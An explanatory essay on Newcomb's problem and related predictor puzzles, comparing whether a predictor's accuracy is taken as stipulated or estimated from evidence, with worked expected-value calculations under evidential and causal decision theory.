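# Predictors in thought experiments: taking their existence as given or estimating it from evidence

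## The puzzles and the question they raise

Some of the best-known puzzles in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose, involve a predictor, which is a being or machine that forecasts what someone will choose and acts on the forecast. For instance, a stranger puts two boxes in front of you and says that she predicted yesterday which of them you would take, and filled one of them accordingly. If this happened on the street, you would probably doubt her, but readers of the puzzle are supposed to believe her and then say what they would do.

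A reader can accept the stranger's power as a fact of the story, as someone solving a chess problem accepts the position in the diagram, or treat it as a claim that needs evidence and may be false. These two approaches sometimes lead to different advice. Working out when they do requires a closer look at the puzzles and a little probability.

### Newcomb's problem

Most of the debate began with a puzzle by William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California. According to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it at a party in 1963 from a mutual friend at Princeton, Martin David Kruskal. Nozick published it in a 1969 essay, and philosophers have argued about it ever since.

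The usual version today has two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before you choose, the predictor forecasts your choice. She puts the million in the opaque box if she expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects you to take both. You know all of this, but not what she predicted.

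| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's skill. She has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly leave with $1 million if you take only the opaque box and $1,000 if you take both. One-boxers therefore tend to leave much richer than two-boxers, which looks like an excellent reason to take one box.

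The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted. The million is either in the opaque box or not, and nothing you do now will change that. If it is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument, because one option is better in every possible state of the world. A two-boxer can admit that she expects to find the opaque box empty. In her view, the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and choosing irrationally now would not put the million in the box.

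Neither argument has won general acceptance. In 1974, Gardner let Nozick, who had gone through the readers' letters, write *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, an instalment of Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 wanted to take one box and 37 wanted to take both. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) still finds no consensus after fifty-seven years.

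### Credence, evidence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose a drawer holds ten coins, nine fair and one with heads on both sides, and a friend takes one out without looking. Your credence that she holds the two-headed coin should be 0.1. This is your prior, the credence you have before you get new evidence.

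She now tosses the coin three times and gets three heads. How far this should move you depends on two conditional probabilities, that is, probabilities of one thing given another. Given the two-headed coin, the probability of three heads is 1. Given a fair coin, it is ½ × ½ × ½, or 0.125. Your posterior, the credence you should have after the tosses, is the share of the total probability of three heads that comes from the two-headed coin:

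(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.125) ≈ 0.47

Three heads in a row have taken you from one in ten to nearly even odds.

Now someone offers to sell you, for $7, a ticket that pays $10 if the next toss lands heads. The expected value of the ticket is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Before the three tosses, the probability of heads was 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the ticket was worth $5.50 and you should have refused it. After the tosses, the probability is about 0.735, so the ticket is worth about $7.35 and you should buy it. If the example had said at the start that the coin has two heads, the ticket would have been worth $10 both before and after the tosses.

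### Three theories of choice

The two arguments about the boxes use different probabilities to calculate expected value. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so it uses the probability of each outcome given the act. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, calculate the expected values for a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, a figure they supply themselves. One-boxing comes to 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Two-boxing comes to 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and would do so at accuracies far below 90 per cent.

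Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. Your choice has no effect on what the predictor put in the box yesterday, so CDT evaluates both acts using the same credence, *p*, that the million is there. One-boxing then has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing whatever *p* is.

Nozick used another case to explain why someone might ignore the strong correlation between choice and contents. A man does not know which of two men is his father. Only one of them carried a gene that causes both a fatal disease in middle life and a leaning towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he takes up baseball because an academic career would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's career cannot change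 who his father is. CDT's defenders think the one-boxer makes the same mistake. One-boxers have to explain how the two cases differ, though Nozick himself warned that resemblance to a clear case is not enough to settle an unclear one.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates policies rather than single acts, where a policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation one might face. It recommends the policy that looks best from the prior. Someone who follows UDT therefore still takes into account possibilities that she knows, from observation, did not come about. In Newcomb's problem, UDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is good at detecting policies, because a policy of one-boxing then looks better in advance than a policy of two-boxing. A different puzzle shows what sets UDT apart from EDT.

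### Two muggings

In counterfactual mugging, Omega (the usual name for the predictor in internet versions of these puzzles) tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails. According to LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the debate took place, you should keep your money under CDT and EDT but pay under UDT.

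In Pascal's mugging, which has no predictor, a stranger who shows no weapon asks you for $5 and says that if you refuse, he will use powers from outside our world to harm an astronomically large number of people. You hardly believe him, but the harm he describes is so large that, even multiplied by a tiny credence, it seems to outweigh $5.

Counterfactual mugging takes Omega's reliability as given. In Pascal's mugging, a man asks for $5 with no such guarantee, and the puzzle is how much to believe him. Newcomb's problem is usually told with the predictor's skill guaranteed, though Nozick's original version is less simple.

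### What Nozick said about trusting the predictor

In his 1969 essay, Nozick asks you to suppose a being in whose power to predict your choices "you have enormous confidence". He bases this confidence on the being's record. It has often predicted your choices correctly and has never, "so far as you know", been wrong about them. It has also often predicted correctly what other people, many of them similar to you, would choose in the same situation with the boxes. Nozick says one might tell a longer story, but "all this leads you to believe" that the prediction will almost certainly be correct.

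The original predictor has a track record, and Nozick does not say that it is infallible. He stipulates that the record exists and that you have drawn a confident conclusion from it. But your belief that today's prediction is accurate rests on evidence, and with the words "so far as you know" he allows that the evidence could be incomplete. He treats the being's nature as an optional detail. In 1969 he suggests a friendly visitor from another planet with advanced science. In 1974 he suggests either a graduate student from another planet, who measures brain states to test a theory of human psychology, or God. Both versions include the record of past successes, but the later one omits "so far as you know".

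Other writers changed more. Schmidtz and Wright made one of Nozick's two opaque boxes transparent for ease of exposition and changed "enormous confidence" to 90 per cent. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an online encyclopedia entry, keeps the predictor's record and specifies it as 67 earlier games without an error. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a philosophy paper, omits the record and describes the predictor as one "whom you know to be (nearly) infallible", giving the conclusion without the evidence Nozick offered for it.

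Even a long record can be ambiguous, because "right 90 per cent of the time" can mean more than one thing. Suppose that 95 people in every 100 take both boxes, and that a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. She is right 95 per cent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer, and all of them go home with nothing. The one-box argument depends on the probability that the prediction matches the choice, given the choice made. Neal calls this probability *R* and, for simplicity, assumes it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. From here on, "accuracy" means this probability. Nozick's record does not quite supply it, since he never says how many of the earlier players took one box.

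### Two readings

On the *stipulated* reading, the predictor exists and is accurate because the author of the thought experiment says so. The chooser does not wonder whether the stranger is a fraud, because in the story she is not one. The chooser only has to work out what it is rational to do given those facts. Neal includes something close to this in his conditions for a proper Newcomb problem. His participants have evidence about the set-up, including *R*, which they consider strong enough that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken while they deliberate. This keeps Nozick's idea that the belief rests on evidence, but settles the belief before the participants start to deliberate.

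On the *estimated* reading, the chooser has some credence, *q*, that a predictor of accuracy *R* is really at work, and the rest of her credence goes to other explanations of what she has seen and heard, such as trickery or luck. Evidence raises or lowers *q*, as the three heads did with the coin, and she accounts for the remaining doubt when she chooses. The blog post *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016) takes this approach and raises the question of how likely it is that such a being exists. One commenter, writing as Manta, gave an example in which a flawless record is no evidence of predictive ability. For each of 1,000 coin tosses, a program creates one "being" that calls heads and one that calls tails, then deletes whichever was wrong. The being that survives to the end has made 1,000 correct calls but has no ability to predict the next toss.

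Thirteen of the 148 Gardner readers thought the conditions of the puzzle impossible or inconsistent, and another four held that the predictor cannot exist because assuming that he does leads to a contradiction. For someone convinced of a contradiction, *q* is zero, and no record of past successes could raise it. But a chooser on the estimated reading can grant that a predictor is possible, and even that the stranger in front of her may be one, and still ask how much of her decision should rest on that possibility.

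## What it means to take a premise as given

On the stipulated reading, the predictor is accurate because the puzzle's author says so. Taking this as given could mean that the predictor is accurate in the story, whatever the people in it believe, that the chooser is certain of its accuracy, or that the chooser has strong evidence for its accuracy but still doubts it a little.

### Three meanings of "given"

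The earlier coin example is enough to show how the three differ. A friend took one coin from a drawer of nine fair coins and one two-headed coin, and the claim is that her coin has two heads.

Suppose the claim is true, but she has not tossed the coin yet. You have no evidence about this coin, so your credence should still be 0.1. Now suppose her coin is fair, but you dreamt last night that she would draw the two-headed one, and you fully believe the dream. You are certain of the claim, although it is false and you have no evidence for it. Or suppose her coin is fair and lands heads ten times in a row. Your credence in the claim should now be about 0.99, so you have strong evidence for a false claim but are not certain of it.

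Someone now offers you a bet on the next toss. You win $10 if it lands heads and lose $5,000 if it lands tails. If you are certain that the coin has two heads, you should accept, because you are certain to win. If you have only seen ten heads in a row, the probability of tails is still about 0.0044, so the bet loses you about $12 on average and you should decline. If the coin really has two heads but you have seen no tosses, you should also decline, even though you would have won, because as far as you know the probability of tails is 0.45. An author who writes only "the coin has two heads" has not told the reader whether you are certain of this, have some evidence for it, or have none.

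A thought experiment like Newcomb's problem involves an author, a reader, and a chooser. The author decides what is true in the story, and the reader learns it from the author and gives a verdict. The chooser is a character in the story who doesn't know about the author and can rely only on what she has seen and been told. Because Newcomb's problem uses "you" to put the reader in the chooser's place, it is easy to assume that the chooser knows everything the reader knows.

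A commenter on the blog post *Philosophical thought experiments* (2015) objected to a case by the philosopher Michael Huemer that involves killing a homeless man. Huemer stipulates that the killer will suffer no reprisals and that nothing else about the man's future gives the killer a reason to spare him. The commenter asked how the killer could know all this, and objected that "Hypothetical-you has to act on knowledge hypothetical-you has in the scenario." The commenter is right that stipulating a fact does not by itself make the character know it. But an author can separately stipulate what the chooser believes, as Nozick did when he gave his chooser "enormous confidence" in the predictor. If that confidence is supposed to be reasonable, the author should also explain where it came from, as Nozick did by giving the predictor a track record.

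### The convention about Omega

Internet versions of Newcomb's problem often give Omega a track record too, but they also rely on a convention about how far the chooser trusts it. When someone on LessWrong objected that nobody could have good enough reason to believe in Omega, a commenter under mwengler's *Is Omega Impossible?* (2012) answered that the difficulty doesn't arise in the puzzle, where you are sure by hypothesis that Omega is honest and reliable. On this convention, Omega is trustworthy in the story and the chooser is certain of it, so she doesn't have to wonder whether the million dollars is real, whether Omega will change the rules halfway through, or whether it has a hidden purpose.

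The convention allows the predictor's accuracy to vary between problems. LessWrong describes Omega as a perfect predictor in some problems and an almost perfect one in others. A chooser can be certain that Omega is right 99 per cent of the time and still be unsure whether it is right today. The chooser can have this doubt without suspecting that Omega is a fraud, so it does not conflict with the convention.

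The convention that Omega is always honest also gives the chooser more certainty than Nozick did, since his chooser could in principle have been wrong about the being. A reader who assumes such honesty when reading Nozick changes the puzzle, though perhaps not in a way that matters to the argument Nozick wanted to have.

### Why accept the premise

The best reason to accept a stipulation is that it lets you vary one thing at a time. Huemer argues this in an essay against Ayn Rand's Objectivism, excerpted on the economics blog EconLog in 2014. He compares stipulations to the controls in an experiment and borrows an example from David Hume. Suppose that everyone's paper money doubled overnight and nothing else changed. Nobody would be better off, because the country would have the same capital and labour as before, and sellers could double their prices. No real country can double everyone's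 money without changing something else, which is why Huemer finds the imagined case useful. It separates the amount of money from everything that normally changes with it.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accuracy has to be held fixed for CDT and EDT to disagree. Readers who are free to doubt the predictor can give the same answer for different reasons. mwengler, for example, would take one box, but because he thinks Omega is probably a con man. Magicians seem to seal an envelope in advance, then push the signed card in through a slit afterwards. Omega could presumably use a similar trick to put the million in the box after you leave the other one alone, or to remove it if you reach for both. If you believe that, you expect taking one box to *cause* the million to be there, so CDT recommends it too, and a convinced two-boxer could agree with all of mwengler's reasoning. To rule this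 out, authors stipulate that the predictor has already acted and can no longer touch the boxes.

Accepting the premise for the sake of argument also doesn't commit you to believing it. Huemer's example is "If you lose your mittens, you will get no pie", which does not claim that you will lose them. He points out that two "if" statements can still add up to a conclusion without an "if" in it. Applied to the boxes, his form of argument goes like this:

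1. If CDT is correct, then it would be rational to take both boxes if you faced an accurate predictor.
2. If you faced an accurate predictor, it would not be rational to take both boxes.
3. Therefore, CDT is not correct.

Two-boxers reject the second line, but they have to do so because of what they think about rationality, not merely because nobody has ever met an accurate predictor.

A commenter on EconLog objected that in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. On a dry day, "If it's raining, then the streets are dry" counts as true. If the statements about the boxes worked like that, and no accurate predictor existed, then "it would be rational to take both" and "it would not be rational to take both" would each be true of someone facing a predictor, and the conclusion would not follow. Huemer's essay had already specified that by "if" he means "if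 this *were* true, that *would* be true".

That answers the objection for premises that are false but possible. The objection still applies to impossible premises, because on the most common philosophical account of these "would" statements, anything would be true if something impossible were. So the predictor doesn't have to be real, or even likely, for Huemer's argument to work, but it seems she does have to be possible.

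### Fighting the hypothetical

People who challenge a premise are sometimes avoiding the question. *Please Don't Fight the Hypothetical* (TimS, 2012) illustrates this with a case from criminal law. Bob sets fire to a house with Charlie inside and throws salt over his shoulder, sincerely believing that this protects everyone in a burning building. Charlie dies. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, Bob killed Charlie "knowingly" only if he was aware that his act was practically certain to kill. Bob believed the salt would protect Charlie, so he did not kill him knowingly.

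A law student might reply that no jury would believe Bob. TimS agrees that a jury would convict him, and thinks the jury would probably be right to, but says that this is a point about how lawyers prove a state of mind. The case is there to teach what the state of mind is. In the same way, someone who responds to a runaway trolley by saying that they would call the police has told you nothing about whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. (The case also shows how far apart the reader and the chooser can be. Bob is certain that the salt works, and the reader knows that it doesn't.)

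Scott Alexander suggested a way to handle such replies in *The Least Convenient Possible World* (2009). He imagines a doctor who could save ten dying patients by killing a healthy traveller and transplanting his organs. Someone might say the doctor shouldn't, because the patients' bodies would reject the organs. Alexander would then ask about a world in which all the organs are compatible. According to LessWrong's summary of his argument, people who stop at the first objection may be technically correct, but they miss a chance to discover their real reasons.

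The same method works on the boxes. Suppose you say that you would take both because the stranger is probably a fraud. You can check this reason by imagining that she isn't. If you would now take only one, your doubt about her was your only reason for taking both, and you may not disagree with EDT. If you would still take both, the doubt was irrelevant and you probably accept the dominance argument.

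Not every premise should be taken as given. One commenter told TimS that people in real debates often construct hypotheticals that assume their own side of the dispute, so anyone who accepts one has lost before starting. TimS largely agreed and endorsed dodging loaded questions. He also edited his post to say that his thesis was "Notice and Justify changing the subject", which is much weaker than the title. That thesis lets you refuse a premise as long as you know you are doing so and can say why.

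Another commenter thought that authors could prevent many of these fights by asking a clearer question, such as which choice in Newcomb's problem maximises expected monetary gain, instead of "What do you choose?" Nobody could then answer that they don't really need a million dollars. The main disagreement would remain, though, because CDT and EDT use different probabilities to calculate the expected gain, and each would still give its usual answer.

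### When a premise asks for too much belief

A reader can agree to a stipulation without managing to imagine it. Another commenter on TimS's post remembered a morality quiz that told participants to assume their knowledge was certain. In one question, the only way to save five children from a burning building was to stab a fireman with a piece of glass and pull him off his ladder, so that his body would cushion their fall. The commenter doubted that anyone could be more than 1 per cent confident that this would work. People who say no may object to killing one person to save five, or some part of them may still think the plan is ridiculous. It is hard to tell which, so the stipulation fails to provide the control Huemer wanted, even though everybody agreed to it.

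mwengler thinks that Omega has a similar problem. Millions of people have watched magicians do things that look impossible, and nobody concludes that the magicians have special powers. A record of 100 correct predictions out of 100 would practically rule out lucky guessing. It would do little to rule out a good conjuror, who could produce the same record. A reader who tries to picture the record may therefore end up picturing a trick, and her feeling about what to do with the boxes may be a feeling about tricks.

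Some philosophers distrust outlandish cases in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), Kathleen Wilkes wanted philosophy "to use science fact rather than science fiction or fantasy". Her main targets were stories about personal identity in which people split in two like amoebas. She thought we would not know what to say if we met such a person, and that the stories leave out the background we would need to judge. She also argued that the laws that describe living things are connected, so an author can't change one and keep the rest. Daniel Kendrick made much the same point against Huemer in a comment on EconLog. He wrote that you can't imagine a world exactly like ours except that water freezes at 50 degrees, because many other things would have to be different too.

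This has some force against predictors. If a being can tell in advance what nearly everyone will choose, people's choices must depend on something the being can observe beforehand. Someone who accepts the being's accuracy but still pictures herself as able to choose either way until the last second may not have imagined the case at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia shares some of Wilkes's worry but proposes a more detailed story as the remedy. It also rejects her demand that imagined cases obey the known laws of nature. Physicists can learn something by asking whether stars would have formed after the big bang if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Stoner and Swartwood go further in *Fanciful Examples*. They set out three criteria that an example must meet to persuade, and argue that being fanciful has little or nothing to do with meeting them. In their view,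 the usual objections are really to the misuse of examples, and realistic examples can be misused in the same way.

A more direct reply is also available for Newcomb's problem, because the puzzle needs very little fantasy. Several commenters told mwengler that Omega doesn't have to be infallible. At the usual stakes, EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss, and one commenter claimed to have guessed who would take one box slightly more often than chance. mwengler accepted this but asked why anyone bothers with Omega if an ordinary person would do. Another commenter said that an ordinary predictor would tempt readers to answer that they would outwit her, which is no more interesting than solving the trolley problem with a hand grenade you happen to be carrying.

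A modest predictor is easy to believe in, so using one removes the worry about unreliable imagination. But it also reopens questions that Omega's reputation had settled. If she does better than chance by asking people what they will do and believing them, then, as one of mwengler's critics noted, the best plan is to promise to take one box and then take both.

### When a premise is impossible

Some premises can't be true. mwengler asked what would happen if a problem included the premise that 2 + 2 = 5 but left the rest of arithmetic unchanged. Since 2 + 2 is also 4, it follows that 4 = 5, and subtracting 4 from both sides gives 0 = 1. Ordinary logic lets you prove any statement from a contradiction, so the problem no longer has right and wrong answers. mwengler suspected that Newcomb's problem contains a similar contradiction that is harder to see.

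That would be a serious objection if it were true, but mwengler did not derive the contradiction, as a commenter pointed out. (The philosopher J. L. Mackie did argue that the case cannot occur, based on how the predictor might work.) The kind of impossibility also matters. Nobody can build a frictionless plane, yet the idea contains no contradiction and physicists reason with it all the time. We could reason in the same way about a predictor that is beyond any possible technology. Only a contradictory predictor would undermine the argument as assuming 2 + 2 = 5 would.

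Even a contradiction can be informative if the thought experiment is meant to test for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the old example of an all-powerful God who has to create a stone too heavy for God to lift. It is meant to cast doubt on the idea of unlimited power, and we don't have to believe in the stone for it to do that. Similarly, if someone found a contradiction in Newcomb's problem, it would show that an infallible predictor and a free chooser can't exist together. It would not show whether CDT or EDT is right about choosers who face a fallible predictor.

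A short puzzle from the same forum shows how a stipulation can go wrong without being contradictory. Omega, which never lies and is never mistaken, appears and says it has predicted that you will give it $5. What do you do? The LessWrong member who posed the question thought you would obviously pay, because otherwise Omega would not have predicted it. Many people still feel that they could keep their money.

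Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot: Omega is never wrong, it makes this announcement to you, and you would refuse anyone who made it. If you would refuse, an infallible Omega will never make the announcement to you. So an author who stipulates that Omega is infallible and has made the announcement has already settled what you do. The question "What do you do?" is then misleading, because it suggests that both choices are still possible.

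Newcomb's problem avoids this trouble because the predictor doesn't tell you her prediction. Even if she is infallible, you can take one box and find the million, or take both and find the opaque box empty. Making the predictor less accurate also avoids it. If Omega is right only 99 per cent of the time, it may have wrongly predicted the choice of someone who refuses to hand over the $5. An objection to one Omega puzzle therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the others. One reply to mwengler made the same point and advised checking separately whether each puzzle makes sense.

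### From the story to a real decision

If you accept every premise, you might conclude that you should take one box from an accurate predictor. That conclusion depends on the predictor being accurate, so it doesn't follow that you should take one box from a stranger in the street. To decide what to do with the stranger, you need to know how likely they are to predict accurately, what you should do if they don't, and how much you stand to gain or lose either way.

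In the fireman case, taking the premise as given can reverse the answer. If the plan works with probability *p*, attacking him leads to 1 + 5 × (1 − *p*) expected deaths, because he dies and the five children also die unless the plan works. Leaving him alone leads to five deaths, because he lives and the children die. In the quiz *p* is 1, so attacking him leads to one death, and someone who cares only about the number of deaths should attack. At the 1 per cent that the commenter found believable, attacking him leads to 5.95 expected deaths. The two options are equal when *p* is 0.2. A person can therefore consistently say yes in the quiz and no at every real fire.

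In practice, even *p* is hard to estimate. Another commenter in the same discussion observed that people who feel 99 per cent certain are not right 99 per cent of the time, so we can't simply use that feeling as the probability in the calculation. The commenter also worried about the precedent, since a rule that lets people kill whenever they feel sure of saving others would lead to many deaths that the story leaves out.

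mwengler's greatest worry was about carrying Omega over into life in this way. The forum was interested in how to program an artificial intelligence, and mwengler feared that a machine designed to take Omega at face value would also believe the far more numerous people who might pretend to be Omega. One commenter answered that nobody was proposing to build a machine that can't recognise a con man. Another explained that Omega problems are not meant to prepare anyone for meeting Omega. They are idealised tests that bring out the strengths and weaknesses of formal decision theories. Chris Leong later gave a name to the mistake of assuming that the only reason to study an imaginary situation is to learn what to do in that exact situation. He called it the "Direct Application Fallacy" in a 2018 post, which LessWrong's *Hypotheticals* page lists among the forum's contributions to this debate.

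These replies successfully defend the puzzles, because a rule for dealing with accurate predictors does not require you to believe everyone who claims to be one. However, mwengler is right that the puzzles leave out a step every real chooser has to take, which is working out whether a stranger is honest. Someone who accepts Omega's honesty by convention gets no practice at this.

Doubt about a premise does not always favour doing the ordinary thing. In the discussion of TimS's post, one participant imagined standing at a railway switch, apparently with five people tied to one track and one to the other. Some of them might turn out to be lifelike mannequins, but the one person could be a mannequin just as easily as the five, so the mere possibility of a mistake is no reason to leave the switch alone. Doubts about a predictor can likewise favour either choice. You have a reason to take both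 boxes if the stranger might have filled them at random, but a reason to take only the opaque one if she might be a conjuror who can still empty it when she sees you reach for the other.

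## Newcomb's problem with a doubtful predictor

Whether EDT recommends taking one box or both depends on the predictor's accuracy *R*, your credence *q* that she is genuine, and how much larger one prize is than the other. At the usual stakes, EDT can recommend taking one box even if you are 99 per cent sure that she is a fraud.

### When the predictor is given

Suppose you are sure of the predictor's accuracy. Schmidtz and Wright explain that Richard Jeffrey, who developed the version of decision theory that EDT relies on, added a second table to the usual table of payoffs. It gives the probability of each state of the world given each act. For Newcomb's problem it looks like this:

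| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | *R* | 1 − *R* |
| You take both boxes | 1 − *R* | *R* |

One-boxing is therefore worth *R* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is worth more when

*R* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which simplifies to *R* > 0.5005. If the predictor is right 51 per cent of the time, one-boxing is worth $510,000 and two-boxing is worth $491,000.

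Put another way, if you leave the clear box, you give up a certain $1,000, but the probability that you will find the million is *R* instead of 1 − *R*. The gap between these probabilities is 2*R* − 1. With $1,000,000 at stake, a gap of 0.001 is worth $1,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the gap is larger than 0.001.

Nozick did not expect people to behave this way. He presumed that if the being were right with a probability of only 0.6, each of us would take both boxes, although under EDT one-boxing would have an expected value of $600,000 and two-boxing only $401,000. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take one box. If Nozick was right, that would be awkward for EDT, because it would suggest that people are drawn to one-boxing by near-certainty and abandon it while its expected value is still much higher than that of two-boxing.

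### Adding doubt about the predictor

Now suppose you have credence *q* that a predictor of accuracy *R* is at work. If she isn't, whoever filled the box had no insight into your choice. They might have tossed a coin, or they might leave the box empty for everyone. Let *m* be the probability that the million is there in that case. Suppose also that your own choice tells you nothing about whether the predictor is genuine. The expected values are then:

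One-boxing: *q* × *R* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × *m* × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: *q* × (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × *m* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The term with *m* is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. One-boxing is worth more when

*q*(2*R* − 1) > 0.001

If the predictor would never be wrong, so that *R* = 1, EDT recommends one-boxing when *q* is above 0.1 per cent. If *R* = 0.9, *q* must be above 0.125 per cent.

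For example, suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that the stranger is a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, and a 99 per cent chance that she is a fraud who never puts anything in the opaque box. One-boxing is worth 0.01 × $900,000 = $9,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $100,000 + $1,000 = $2,000. If you think that frauds fill the box on a coin toss instead, both figures rise by $495,000, and one-boxing is still ahead by $7,000.

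The reason is that if you take one box from a fraud of this kind, you lose only the $1,000 in the clear box, whereas if you take both boxes from a genuine predictor, you can expect to be hundreds of thousands of dollars worse off than people who took one. EDT therefore recommends taking one box even when there is only a small chance that she is genuine.

So a follower of EDT who accepts the predictor as part of the story and one who merely thinks she might be real will usually make the same choice. Their choices differ only when the doubt is very strong or the predictor would be barely better than chance even if she were real. At *R* = 0.51, *q* has to be above 5 per cent for EDT to favour taking one box. Very strong doubt can be reasonable. If someone with no track record stopped you in the street, you might well put the chance that she can predict your choices below 1 in 800, and EDT would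 then favour taking both boxes.

### When the prizes are closer together

The 0.001 in these formulas is the small prize divided by the large one. If the prizes are closer in size, the certain money in the clear box matters more, so the agent needs more confidence in the predictor before EDT recommends giving that money up.

| Large prize ÷ small prize | *R* must exceed, if *q* = 1 | *q* must exceed, if *R* = 1 | *q* must exceed, if *R* = 0.9 | *q* must exceed, if *R* = 0.6 |
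|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1% | 1.25% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 10% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 50% | 62.5% | never enough |

If the clear box holds $1,000 and the opaque box may hold $2,000, ordinary doubt about the predictor is enough to change which choice EDT recommends. According to EDT, someone who accepts as given that the predictor is 90 per cent accurate should take only the opaque box, but someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the predictor is genuine should take both.

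These ratios should measure how much you value the prizes, which may not be proportional to the dollar amounts. Neal notes that some versions of the puzzle use a ratio of 100 or 10, perhaps because few people value $1,000,000 a thousand times as much as $1,000. If you badly need $1,000 for this month's rent, you might value the million only ten times as much. The third row of the table then applies, and at *R* = 0.9 a 10 per cent chance that the predictor is genuine would not be enough to justify taking only one box.

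### Why CDT gives the same answer throughout

In CDT, the credence that the million is in the box is the same for both acts, and doubt about the predictor can change it. For example, if you decide that she is probably a fraud who leaves every box empty, you should expect less money. But two-boxing is still worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever *q* and *R* are, so showing that the predictor probably isn't genuine doesn't strengthen a CDT two-boxer's argument against EDT.

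All of this assumes that your choice has no influence on what is in the box. If it might have some, CDT also has a threshold for taking one box. In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, Weber (2016) considers a being that may be able to see your choice before it finally fills the box, and finds that you should take one box if your credence that it can do this is at least 0.001. This equals EDT's threshold for an infallible predictor, but here the credence is that the being can cheat, not that it can foresee your choice.

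### Learning accuracy from a record

So far, the value of *R* has been given, but a real chooser would have to estimate it, most naturally from the predictor's past results.

Suppose you begin with a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. You then watch the predictor make *n* predictions, all of them correct. If her accuracy is *R*, the probability of this is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ. Low accuracies make a long run of successes very improbable, so they lose nearly all their weight, while accuracies close to 1 keep most of theirs. The probability that the next prediction will be correct is the average accuracy under the new weights:

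∫*R*ⁿ⁺¹ d*R* / ∫*R*ⁿ d*R* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, this comes to 1001/1002, or about 0.999. The record does not justify complete certainty, and it shouldn't. A predictor who makes one mistake in every 1,000 predictions would still have a perfect run of 1,000 more than a third of the time.

The same formula gives 2/3 after a single success, well above 0.5005. A follower of EDT with a uniform prior would therefore leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the predictor get one person right. This seems far too quick, and the cause is the prior. A uniform prior assigns a 10 per cent credence to the stranger's accuracy being above 0.9, which is much more than most of us would assign.

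Someone more sceptical might start with a credence of one in a million that the stranger has an accuracy of 0.99, and otherwise assume that she is guessing, with an even chance of being right each time. Each success is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 times as probable if she is genuine as if she is guessing, so it multiplies the odds that she is genuine by 1.98. After ten successes, *q* is about 0.0009, and EDT still recommends taking both boxes. The eleventh raises *q* to about 0.0018, and EDT then recommends taking only one box, although the chooser still thinks it more than 99 per cent likely that the stranger is guessing. After thirty successes, *q* is above 0.99.

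So at these stakes a fairly short record of correct predictions can overcome a great deal of initial scepticism, provided the only alternative is luck, but not if the chooser rules out prediction from the start. According to Weber, the philosopher George Schlesinger argued in 1974 that no amount of past evidence could increase the chooser's confidence in the being, and considered free will inherently unpredictable. Someone who is certain that free choices are unpredictable assigns all her credence to *R* = 0.5. After 1,000 correct predictions, she would have to believe she had seen a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, where 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has more than 300 digits. Most people would sooner question their theory of free will or suspect a trick.

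### What a record leaves out

A tally of successes can also mislead by mixing the two kinds of chooser. Isaac Levi raised this problem early in the debate, in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975). He took the statement that the predictor is highly accurate to mean only that nearly all of her predictions are correct. According to Neal, Levi argued that this makes the solution indeterminate, because the overall figure doesn't fix the accuracy *R* that EDT needs.

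The predictor in the earlier example forecasts two-boxing for everybody. If 990 of 1,000 players took both boxes, she was 99 per cent accurate, but she left the opaque box empty every time. If you know her method, you know that the box is empty. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 and taking one gets you nothing, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both.

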